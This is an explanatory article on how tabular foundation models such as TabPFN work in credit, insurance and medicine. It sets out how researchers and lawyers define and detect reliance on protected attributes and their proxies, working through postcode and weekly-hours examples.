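# Detecting reliance on protected attributes and their proxies inside tabular foundation models

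## Tabular foundation models and their use in lending, insurance and medicine

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows. Its developer pretrains it once on millions of tables and does not change its weights afterward. To estimate whether an applicant will default, a bank gives the model its past loans and their outcomes, along with a row for the applicant with the outcome left blank. The model returns a probability of default. The best-known family, TabPFN, comes from the German company Prior Labs.

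Lenders, insurers and hospitals keep most of their data about people in tables. For decades their strongest prediction method was gradient-boosted trees, which require training a new model for each table. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on the company's newest model, reports that tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on the standard benchmarks. The law limits how far sex, race or age may influence decisions in these sectors, so it matters how these models use information about those attributes.

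### A loan table and one forward pass

Suppose a lender has five old loans on file and one new applicant. The figures are invented.

| Borrower | Income (€ thousand) | Years in job | Weekly hours | Loan (€ thousand) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 9 | 40 | 15 | repaid |
| B | 24 | 2 | 22 | 12 | defaulted |
| C | 38 | 6 | 38 | 10 | repaid |
| D | 27 | 1 | 24 | 14 | defaulted |
| E | 29 | 7 | 20 | 6 | repaid |
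| F | 28 | 5 | 24 | 9 | ? |

Rows A to E are the context rows, which are the labelled examples, and row F is the query row. The lender passes all six to the network together. The numbers run through its layers once from input to output (a forward pass), which produces a probability for each outcome, perhaps 30 percent for default. If the lender then supplies five different loans, or a clinic supplies blood tests with diagnoses, the same weights produce predictions for that table instead. This is called in-context learning, which means predicting from examples given as input without changing the weights.

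Boosted trees, by contrast, are trained on the lender's own loans. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a sequence of questions, such as whether their income is above 30,000 or they have been in their job for more than three years, and attaches a prediction to the end of each branch. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that remain. The lender usually repeats this process many times to find good settings, and the resulting model is specific to that table. With a tabular foundation model, the loan history is in the context rather than the weights, so changing the context in effect changes the model. An auditor examining the model that turned F down therefore needs the context rows as well as the network.

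"One forward pass" is a slight simplification. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model by default makes eight passes over differently prepared copies of the table, with columns reordered and values rescaled, and combines the results. Some copies also have extra columns that mix the original ones. The lender can process its old loans once and reuse the stored intermediate results for each applicant. On one high-end graphics processor, a single pass over a million context rows takes about 107 seconds, after which each new prediction takes milliseconds.

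### Tokens, attention and representations

These networks are transformers, the design that also underlies language models. A transformer works on tokens. In a language model a token is a fragment of text, while in a table it is a cell or a whole row, depending on the design. For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer, mainly through an operation called attention. Attention gives token $i$ a weighted average of information from other tokens $j$:

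$$\text{update}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

The network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$. The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, add up to one, and grow with the match between $q_i$ and $k_j$. Because the shares depend on the input table, a network's predictions can depend on income in one table and not in another, even when its weights are frozen.

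TabPFN v2, the 2025 model that much of the interpretability research uses, has a token for every cell. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes TabPFN v2's building block, which applies attention in two directions. Column attention works across the columns of one row, so F's income cell draws on F's hours and loan amount. Row attention works across the rows of one column, so the same cell draws on the incomes of A to E. Researchers do not use these names consistently. Context rows exchange information with each other, but a query row draws only on the context rows, so F's prediction does not depend on who else applied that day.

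Keeping a vector for every cell takes more computation as tables grow, so TabPFN-3 compresses the table earlier, following the design of a competing family of models called TabICL. Attention within each column first relates every value to the rest of that column. Attention across the columns then condenses each row into a single vector, and a long final stage lets the row vectors interact. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Depth Help?* that this final stage has 24 layers and uses 512 numbers per row. Before any attention takes place, the network groups each column with two others, so anyone looking for a single column, such as weekly hours, will find that even the earliest vectors combine it with other columns.

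The representation of a row or cell is its vector at a given layer. At the end, the network compares F's representation with those of the context rows and converts their similarity into a probability, using rules that differ between models.

How well a classifier can predict the outcome from a model's internal representations depends heavily on the layer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the representations of context rows and tested them on predicting the outcome class of query rows. In TabPFN v2, mean accuracy over 49 datasets stayed near chance through most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9 of 12. In TabICLv2, accuracy from the row vectors was already 0.824 after the first in-context layer, compared with 0.864 for the complete model. TabPFN-3 looks more like TabICLv2.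 Gong and colleagues fitted a separate classifier at each depth and measured accuracy of 82.2 percent at layer 2 and 85.6 percent at the last layer, over 72 tasks.

All of these figures concern the outcome the networks are built to predict. Information about sex or race may well be distributed differently across the layers. Still, a test of a single layer can miss information present in the next, and a layer that works well for testing TabICLv2 may be useless in TabPFN v2.

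A model's design also affects how much irrelevant columns change its predictions. In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added shuffled copies of existing columns to 42 real tables, up to seven copies per original. Shuffling removes any link between a copy and the outcome. With seven copies per original, R², the share of variation in the outcome that the predictions explain, fell by a median of 0.0713 for TabDPT, a model with one token per row, and by 0.0014 for TabPFN v2. When they scrambled a single useless column in the query rows and held everything else fixed, TabDPT's predictions typically moved more than 8.5 times as far as TabPFN v2's.

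Because the released models also differ in their training data, the team trained small models of both designs on identical tasks. The row-token model did much worse than the other when only a few columns mattered, and about equally well when all of them did. Early compression does not always cause this weakness, since TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 both stayed close to their original accuracy when extra columns were added. For a lender, this means that a column unrelated to repayment, which might correlate with sex, can change scores more in one model than in another of similar accuracy.

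### Pretraining on synthetic tables

The weights of TabPFN-3 come entirely from artificial data. Prior Labs generates each practice table from a structural causal model, a set of variables in which every variable is a function of its causes plus random noise. The generating program

1. draws the number of rows and columns at random;
2. draws a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with no loops;
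3. gives random values to the variables that have no causes, then works along the arrows, combining the causes of each further variable by one of many formulas;
4. picks some of the variables as features and one as the target, and applies some final processing.

The network receives some rows of such a table with their targets filled in and predicts the targets of the remaining rows. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct targets more probable. TabPFN-3 was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of this data.

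In the ideal case the outcome is Bayesian prediction. Let $D$ stand for the context rows, $x$ for the features of the query row, $y$ for its outcome, and $\varphi$ for a causal model that could have generated the table. The network approximates

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid D)\,d\varphi,$$

which averages the predictions of all candidate causal models and gives more weight to those that are plausible in light of the context. It never carries out the integral; the forward pass delivers an approximate answer directly. The word "causal" promises less here than it seems to. The average runs over causal stories, but the output is a prediction, and a column that goes along with default because of some hidden third factor can serve it as well as a column that brings default about.

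The artificial tables used to pretrain TabPFN-3 contain no data about men and women, so anything the model computes about a borrower's sex must come from the lender's own rows. This argument is weaker for TabDPT, whose developers pretrained it on real tables. It may also be weaker for the commercial "Plus" versions of TabPFN, which accept free text, because names and addresses can introduce associations from outside the lender's data.

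Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* that pretraining on synthetic data may make lending fairer by reducing dependence on historically biased local patterns. Their experiments address accuracy, small samples and rare defaults, but do not test this suggestion. There is reason to doubt it, because the lender gives the model that same biased local history as context.

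Several families of tabular foundation models now compete. TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026, and TabPFN-3.5 followed in September with 220 million weights, about four times as many as TabPFN-3. TabICLv2 works on compressed rows. Mitra keeps a token for each cell but holds the outcome in a separate slot, and its training tables were generated by a mixture of causal models and tree ensembles, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Google's TabFM is among the strongest rivals to TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 Elo points (about 62 wins in 100 pairings, by the standard Elo formula) and uses a tenth of the computing time.

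On BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still outperform tabular foundation models on very large tables, on rows from later dates than the examples, and on rows from groups absent from the examples, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matches them on later dates and new groups when tables above 100,000 rows are excluded. Lenders always predict for later dates, and large lenders also have tables above 100,000 rows.

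### Who uses them

Many publications discuss these models in credit and medicine, but far fewer report anyone using one to decide on a person's loan or treatment. The most concrete case in lending is Creditplus Bank, a German consumer lender in the Crédit Agricole group. In March 2026, Prior Labs (2026) announced that it and Creditplus would use TabPFN to predict which private individuals are eligible for car loans and leases. In its May report, Prior Labs still described this use in the future tense.

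Creditplus plans to use distilled models from Prior Labs rather than run the transformer itself. These are small neural networks or tree ensembles that imitate TabPFN's predictions on one dataset. They run on ordinary processors and can take a form that regulators already know. A distilled tree ensemble has no attention layers and none of the representations described above. Inspecting TabPFN would give the bank only indirect evidence about the model that turns applicants down.

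Other financial uses are less directly tied to decisions about individuals, or harder to identify precisely. The Canadian bank TD is exploring TabPFN for portfolio-level forecasts of growth in lending and mortgages, according to an April announcement by Prior Labs (2026). The business-software company SAP, which completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July, offers TabPFN-3.5-Plus to its customers and mentions payment delays and supplier risk as applications (SAP, 2026). In *How TabPFN is Transforming Financial Risk Management*, Prior Labs claims exceptional results in real financial applications through Taktile, a platform firms use to automate decisions.

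NVIDIA's customer story *NeoSpace Develops Large Tabular Foundation Models for Financial Institutions* makes the boldest claim about consumer credit, that models from a company called NeoSpace improved credit decisions at "one of Latin America's largest private banks". If that is accurate, the models already affect real borrowers. But vendors use the phrase "tabular foundation model" loosely, and the story's description fits either a network trained on the bank's own records or one that works from context rows.

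Benchmark studies provide firmer numbers, but only on accuracy. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults and 27 methods on 7 datasets of losses after default. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results, with the largest gains where data were scarce or defaults rare. These results give lenders a reason to adopt such models, especially for new products with little history. However, TabPFN-3's open licence permits testing but forbids commercial use, including the use of outputs in internal business decisions.

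Medicine has the largest research literature. Prior Labs collected more than 200 published applications of TabPFN, of which 98 are in health care and the life sciences, including diagnosis, prognosis and predicting response to treatment. Only 7 are in financial services, though the company reasonably notes that little work in finance is published. Prior Labs also reports that Oxford Cancer Analytics uses TabPFN on protein data from blood samples to detect lung disease early. Such an application can be well advanced even if no clinician yet acts on its predictions.

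There is little public evidence that insurers use tabular foundation models. The 7 financial papers include work on actuarial modelling, and NVIDIA lists insurance among the industries that have adopted technology like NeoSpace's. Neither is a documented case of a premium or claim decision based on a tabular foundation model. Insurers have little reason to publicise such use, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

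Some lenders use a different kind of transformer. In *From Tabular to Transformers*, the US financial-technology company Chime describes replacing hand-made features, such as averages and rolling counts, with a transformer that processes the raw sequence of events in a customer's account. Chime made this change in four production models, one of which predicts loan default, and reports gains of 13 to 35 percent over its boosted trees on a standard accuracy measure for rare outcomes.

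Affirm, a US lender that finances purchases at the checkout, appears to have done something similar. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reports that a new transformer-based model is in use at US checkouts, where it approves some people whom earlier models declined, including people with no credit score. The model learns from the order and timing of events in a consumer's credit history. An interview with Affirm's president, in PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026), also covers what the model learns from purchases and repayments. It seems to be a sequence model trained on credit histories, with no sign that it uses context rows. Separately, Affirm announced in January 2026 that it was adding current bank balances and cash-flow trends to its credit decisions.

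The distinction matters because information about sex or race enters each kind of model differently. A sequence model learns from the lender's history during training and stores what it learns in its weights, whereas TabPFN receives that history in its context rows, which don't change its weights. A finding about the internals of one kind of model is therefore at most weak evidence about the other.

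*Learned Sequence Representations over Raw Credit Events for Credit-Abuse Scoring* describes an experiment that also combined the two, feeding the output of a pretrained sequence model into TabPFN in place of hand-made features. TabPFN's score on a measure suited to rare events rose from 0.097 to 0.141. The resulting columns no longer have plain names like "weekly hours", which makes it even harder to tell what a prediction is based on.

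### Protected attributes and the question of looking inside

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions the law restricts. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a proxy (a feature that carries information about the attribute) chosen for that purpose. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it rates women lower because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender that requires applicants to work a minimum number of hours a week could cause disparate impact, regardless of its intent, if the rule excludes far more women than men and does little to predict repayment.

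The loan table above has no column for sex. But women work part-time more often than men in most countries, so weekly hours carry some information about sex, and hours combined with income and years in the job may carry more. Suppose F is a woman and the lender declines her. The lender can compare approval rates for men and women if it knows each applicant's sex. It can also change F's hours and see how the score changes. Both tests are output audits, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Neither shows whether the score changed because hours are relevant to F's ability to repay or because they help distinguish women from men.

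Internal analysis, which reads or changes the activations inside the network, might reveal more than an output audit. If a researcher can recover F's sex from the model's representation of her, and changing only that part of the representation changes the prediction, the lender has evidence that approval rates alone do not provide. But internal analysis may also only confirm, with more work, what a careful output audit would have shown.

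## What counts as a proxy and as relying on one

Researchers and lawyers disagree about what a proxy is. Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Stricter definitions also require that the model use the feature, that group membership have caused the feature, or that the feature be useful because of the correlation. The usual test case is postcode in a loan model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system predicts default from postcode and was trained on data that contain nothing about skin colour. Whether the bank discriminates by proxy depends on the definition, and sometimes on facts about its borrowers that inspecting the model would not reveal.

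### The missing group column

Suppose a lender's customers live in two postcodes of equal size, Northside and Southside. Members of a protected group make up 80 percent of the customers in Northside and 20 percent in Southside. Everyone's risk of default follows the same formula:

$$\text{risk}=0.10+0.20\times\text{debt}+0.06\times\text{group}$$

Debt is the customer's debt divided by their yearly income, and is unrelated to group or postcode. Group is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Postcode does not appear, so moving from Southside to Northside does not make a person riskier.

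If the lender's table has a column for group, a regression on enough past loans recovers this formula and gives postcode a coefficient of zero. If the lender deletes the group column, the best it can do is to replace each person's group with the group's share in their postcode. That adds 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 in Northside and 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 in Southside. Postcode gains a coefficient equal to the difference, 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036:

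$$\text{predicted risk}=0.112+0.20\times\text{debt}+0.036\times\text{Northside}$$

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, quote the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor on the same case, in which zip code "will partially proxy for the omitted characteristic". A tabular foundation model has no such coefficients, but if it predicts well with the same loans as context rows, its scores for the two postcodes will also differ by about 3.6 points.

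Deleting the column narrows the average gap between the groups' scores from 6 points to about 2.2, but it also produces new errors. A debt-free non-member in Northside has a true risk of 10 percent but a score of 14.8, because most of the neighbours are members. A debt-free member in Southside has a true risk of 16 percent but a score of 11.2. The lender could avoid both the group term and the postcode term by fitting the full formula and then giving everyone the average group effect, so that the score is 0.13 + 0.20 × debt. Discrimination-free pricing in insurance uses this averaging step.

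Suppose instead that group has no bearing on default, but a factory closure in Northside has raised everyone's risk there by 3.6 points. A lender without a group column would have the same data on past loans as before and would fit the same formula, so neither the model nor its training data can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the default rates of members and non-members within each postcode. Members' rate is 6 points higher in the original case, while the two rates are equal in the factory case.

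Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied a version of this comparison to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. They measured how far a coefficient shifts when they add a variable for the protected attribute to the regression. The standard formula for the uncertainty of that shift flagged none of the insurers, but it overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent when both describe the same prices. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it was also large enough to count as a formal failure. The data describe zip codes rather than individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any company.

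Their regressions explain prices, whereas the Northside regression explains defaults. If an auditor instead regressed the lender's own scores on debt, postcode and group, postcode would keep its coefficient of 0.036 and group would get zero, because the scores are an exact formula in debt and postcode. A shift can appear in a regression of prices only if the auditor's regression is cruder than the company's pricing formula. So postcode can still be standing in for group even when a regression of the model's scores shows no shift.

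Auditors also seldom have a column recording each person's true group. Many infer race from surname and address, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines regressions that use these guesses directly. In the worst case, an auditor infers group from address alone and enters 0.8 for everyone in Northside and 0.2 for everyone in Southside. That column contains the same information as postcode, so no regression can separate the two.

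### Association and use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the rival definitions in one framework. He defines a feature's "capacity" as how accurately it can recreate the protected attribute. In the example, someone who guesses group from postcode is right 80 percent of the time, so postcode has capacity even if the lender never uses it. Capacity also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is unrelated to the attribute across Georgia but strongly related to it in Atlanta, so it would count as a proxy at a local firm but not at a statewide one. An auditor with enough features and populations to choose from can find some capacity almost anywhere.

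Capacity also depends on what the auditor knows. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies using a list of logical rules about how features relate, so if no rule mentions the protected attribute, there are no proxies. This seems wrong as a definition, since Northside's population does not depend on which rules someone has written down, but it does reflect what an audit can realistically find.

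Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require use as well as association. They split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program. The program has proxy use if the intermediate result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and changing that result can change the output. For an intermediate result $X$ and a group $Z$, they measure association by

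$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 when $X$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 when each determines the other. They measure influence as the chance that the decision changes when one person's $X$ gives way to that of another person drawn at random.

For Northside and Southside, $d$ is 0.16. If the lender declines anyone with a predicted risk above 20 percent, the decision depends on postcode for customers whose debt is between 26 and 44 percent of income. If a fifth of customers fall in that band, influence is 0.1, because a random swap changes the postcode half the time. The model has proxy use if both numbers reach limits set by the auditor. Both numbers are the same for the factory version. Datta and colleagues accept this and leave people to judge whether a given use is legitimate, for instance because of business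 necessity.

Datta and colleagues' definition makes finer distinctions when there are many zip codes. They compare banks that lend by zip code in a city with two mostly white and two mostly black zip codes. A bank that approves only the two mostly white zip codes is using a proxy, but one that approves one of each is not, because that grouping is unrelated to race even though zip code predicts race. A third bank conceals its use of a proxy by approving the mostly white zip codes but also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably refuse. Approval is then unrelated to race, so comparing approval rates does not reveal the proxy. They use this case to argue for examining the program itself. The argument is not quite convincing for a program this small, because an auditor could recover the rule by submitting every combination of zip code and interest.

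Datta and colleagues' formal argument is better. Suppose postcode revealed group exactly, and a lender added 6 points for group members and subtracted 6 points for Northside. The two terms would always cancel, so for real customers the score would depend on debt alone. But group is still an input that changes the output, so this should count as using group, and it should still count if the lender replaces the group column with a lookup from postcode. After that replacement, however, the whole calculation is equivalent to 0.20 × debt, and a formula that depends only on something unrelated to group should not count as using group. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on which outputs go with which inputs can satisfy all these principles, so they define proxy use by the steps of the program.

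This is a principled reason to look inside a model, but their definition has drawbacks. It counts the cancelling formula with the lookup as proxy use, even though no customer's score depends on group. It also requires a program with identifiable steps. Their algorithm works through the sub-expressions of decision trees, random forests and logistic regressions, and Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, extend the approach to linear regression. A transformer has no comparable list of meaningful steps. Group information may be spread over many activations, each with little influence, and Datta and colleagues concede that their search can miss a proxy made up of many weak pieces.

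### Causal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. A proxy is something that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst has chosen to label as a proxy. If housing discrimination steers group members to Northside, postcode qualifies. If group and postcode merely share a common cause, it does not, however strong the correlation. A predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination with respect to a proxy $P$ if

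$$\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p))=\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p'))$$

for all values $p$ and $p'$. The notation $do(P=p)$ means setting the proxy to $p$ by intervention, as opposed to selecting people who happen to have that value. Moving a customer to Northside raises the predicted risk by 0.036, so the lender's formula fails.

The intervention also changes any features that postcode influences. Suppose rents in Northside raised residents' debt by 5 percent of income. Postcode would then affect the score through debt, by 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, even if the lender had deleted the postcode column. To remove the effect, the lender would have to keep postcode and give it a coefficient of −0.01. Deleting the column is guaranteed to remove postcode's effect only if postcode influences none of the other features.

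Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for "resolving" variables, which the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts. Their example is choice of department in admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. A regulator who treated choice of neighbourhood as resolving would accept the same formula that another regulator, who treated it as a proxy, would reject. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed only from the joint distribution of group, features, outcomes and predictions can determine in general whether group influences the prediction by an unaccepted route. Inspecting the model's internals does not remove this difficulty, because the missing facts are about housing and employment.

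*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies the causal approach to individuals. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the person belonged to another group. To check this, the analyst estimates the person's unobserved background from what is known about them, changes the group in the causal model, and recalculates everything that group influences. The formula in the example passes if group has no influence on postcode, but if it does, changing group shifts the expected score by 0.6 × 0.036, or about 2.2 points, and the formula is unfair.

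Adding the group column back does not help here, since group would then move the score by the full 6 points. It does help in an example from Kusner and colleagues, where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car colour alone overcharges members of that race. A linear regression that also includes race corrects for their taste in cars and leaves only the part of colour that reflects driving. So whether leaving out the attribute causes unfairness or reduces it depends on whether the attribute itself is linked to the outcome.

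### Legal definitions

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as disparate impact in which the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because it harms the group disproportionately. This definition separates the two stories about Northside. In the original story, postcode predicts default only because it predicts group, and its coefficient falls to zero once group is in the regression. In the factory story, the coefficient stays at 0.036, and the lender causes at most ordinary disparate impact. Proxy discrimination does not require intent. If the lender chose postcode to exclude the group, as in redlining, the case would become disparate treatment.

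Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish three reasons why a protected attribute might predict an outcome, which affect the remedy. The attribute may cause the outcome directly, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. It may stand in for a cause that nobody can measure, such as mistreatment by employers that appears in no dataset. Or it may stand in for something measurable that the firm has not collected. If group members default more often because they have less in savings, and the lender adds a column for savings, postcode is no longer useful as a proxy for group membership. In the first two cases, they argue, a sufficiently capable model will almost inevitably find proxies, and banning the obvious ones only leads it to less obvious ones.

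European law applies a different test. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) analyses direct discrimination, the EU counterpart of disparate treatment. Direct discrimination requires no intent, and a firm generally cannot justify it. Courts have found it where a criterion has an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex. Weerts and colleagues split the claim into capacity and use. For capacity, they read the cases as requiring something close to a deterministic relationship, in which the person would not have met the criterion but for the characteristic. For use, the criterion must have significantly influenced the outcome, though it need not be the main reason.

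Postcode at 80 and 20 percent would almost certainly fail the capacity step, because a fifth of Northside's customers do not belong to the group. The claim would then be one of indirect discrimination, which the lender may defend as proportionate. British courts have gone as far as requiring that a criterion disadvantage only people with the characteristic, although the EU's top court has been somewhat less strict.

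A postcode that is not an inextricable proxy on its own might still be part of one. Weerts and colleagues call a single linked feature a simple proxy and a linked combination of features a complex proxy. Their example is a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be male. Nobody yet knows how complex a combination the courts would accept. To measure the features' capacity to act as a proxy, Weerts and colleagues suggest predicting the protected attribute from all of them, with the same kind of model that the firm uses for its decisions. It is harder to establish whether the firm's model actually uses a complex proxy. An auditor can test a single postcode by changing it and rerunning the model, but for a complex proxy must first work out which combinations of values correspond to which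 group.

### Sharma's test for single features

Lenders need something more routine than a causal diagram. Some sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, without agreed thresholds. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a rule that flags a feature if the group's share in some region of its values is at least

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of all records, and $B$ is the required strength of evidence, or how many times more common the region's values must be among members than among non-members. With $B=19$ and $\pi=0.2$, the threshold $T$ is 3.8/4.6, or 0.826. Fixing $B$ rather than $T$ requires the same strength of evidence for small and large groups. A fixed threshold of 95 percent would require $B=19$ for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3 percent.

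The group makes up 0.8 of Northside and 0.5 overall, so the evidence is 4 to 1. Postcode passes at $B=19$, where the threshold is 0.95, but fails at $B=3$, a value Sharma uses in one illustration, where the threshold is 0.75. The result therefore depends on $B$, which the lender chooses. The test also does not work for postcode when the lender has inferred group from geography, for the reason given above.

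The case for examining regions rather than averages comes from synthetic data. Sharma generated 10,000 records with a group share of 0.2 and concentrated the group in one tenth of a feature's range, near the middle. As this "local pocket" grew stronger, the highest group share in any region, which is the test statistic, rose from 0.30 to 0.91. AUC stayed near 0.52 because non-members lay about equally above and below the pocket.

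That comparison slightly overstates the new test's advantage, because the AUC comes from ranking people by the raw value of the feature. Under the paper's construction, a small classifier that learned where the pocket was would reach an AUC of about 0.74, and mutual information, another standard measure, rose from 0.005 to 0.147. Averages do worse with rare values. For a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" in 1 percent of records, AUC was 0.51 even with a learned score, while the test statistic reached 0.92.

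Sharma also proposes a "feature adjuster" as an alternative to deleting a flagged feature. It learns a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the flagged one, so that the group is not concentrated in any part of the adjusted feature's range. The adjuster needs group labels in training but not when scoring applicants. On synthetic data, it lowered the test statistic by 35 to 72 percent. For strongly predictive proxies, it kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. In Californian census data, where low education indicated membership in a small racial category, one version kept 51 to 89 percent of that accuracy, depending on how strongly it adjusted the feature.

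The author works for Upstart, a US lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. That is a reason for outsiders to repeat the experiments, though the formula for $T$ is simple enough for anyone to check. The test's narrow scope matters more. It covers only simple proxies, so features that each pass can still reveal the group in combination, and the adjuster leaves those combinations in place. It also doesn't measure how the model uses a feature, so a lender could flag postcode even though its model ignores it.

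### Carrying, encoding and depending

A feature can carry group information without the model encoding it or a decision depending on it. Weekly hours, for example, carry information about sex. A tabular foundation model that receives weekly hours may keep that information in its representations, where a probe could recover it, or may discard it in the early layers. Even if the information is still present in the last layer, the predicted risk may be the same with or without it.

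A model relies on group information if changing that information would change its prediction. Reliance is a property of the model, and whether it exists is a narrower question than most of the legal ones. A lender may have a justification for it, and a model without it may still cause disparate impact through a feature such as the factory closure.

Postcode also shows why reliance is hard to establish by changing the inputs. Replacing Southside with Northside in an applicant's row changes the group information and everything else associated with the place, including the closed factory. If a model represents group separately from those other facts, an intervention on its activations could change the group information alone.

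## How group information reaches a prediction

Deleting the sex column from a loan table removes only the most obvious source of information about sex. Other columns may be proxies for it, the outcomes of past loans may reflect how the lender treated women, and a model that processes text may add associations it learned from language.

### Columns without names

TabPFN and TabICL don't use column names. They also convert categories into codes without regard to their meaning (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, *ConTextTab*, 2025), so "female" might become 0 and "male" 1. If a lender renamed its "sex" column without changing the values, every prediction would stay the same.

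The synthetic tables used in pretraining contain no words, so the weights cannot contain a stereotype about women and repayment. Language models, by contrast, learn associations from their training text. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) gives the example of Paris and France, which a language model can connect without help from its input.

The weights still determine how strongly a column associated with default in a few dozen context rows affects the score, and Rezaei Balef and colleagues say it is unclear which general assumptions of this kind the networks have learned. Reliance on sex therefore depends on both the weights and the context rows. A network will probably use the sex column if women in the context rows default more often than otherwise similar men, but the same weights will give it little effect if they don't. Two networks can also treat the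 same column differently, as TabDPT and TabPFN v2 did when Zhao and colleagues scrambled a useless column.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a model called FairTFM to suppress information about whichever column is marked as the protected attribute. In each synthetic pretraining table, they picked a column at random to serve as that attribute and penalised the network when a second output could predict the column from the network's representations. A bank using FairTFM marks sex as the protected attribute in its context rows, and the network suppresses information about sex for that table only. The weights encode a general procedure rather than a concept of sex, and the bank's marking determines which column it applies to.

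Causal pretraining doesn't rule out reliance on protected attributes or their proxies. Liu and Khalil (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, found that TabPFN was robust to spurious correlations but improved fairness only moderately and inconsistently. Pretraining on real tables doesn't clearly increase reliance either. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, found that TabDPT, which is pretrained on real tables, often had gaps between groups similar to or smaller than those of models with synthetic pretraining, although they had expected it to pick up more real-world bias.

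### Protected columns and proxies

Group information reaches a prediction most directly through a protected column in the table, and leaving the query row's entry blank does not prevent this. In 2026 experiments by Kenfack and colleagues, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 never received the query row's protected attribute, yet their predictions were among the most unequal of the models tested.

Proxies can explain such a result. In their 2025 study, Kenfack and colleagues measured how much the other columns reveal about the protected attribute by giving the model context rows that included it and having the model predict it for the query rows. TabPFN v2 predicted the attribute correctly for 77.2 percent of people in a census task about income, 91.4 percent in one about public health coverage and 64.0 percent in one about employment. These accuracies measure what Tschantz calls capacity, using the same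 kind of model that makes the decisions.

Such accuracies should be compared with the accuracy of assigning everyone to the largest group. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN v2 predicted group membership with 80.2 percent accuracy and an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of a group found) of 89.0. Assigning everyone to a group that makes up 80.2 percent of the data would give the same two scores, so the other columns may reveal nothing about group membership in that dataset.

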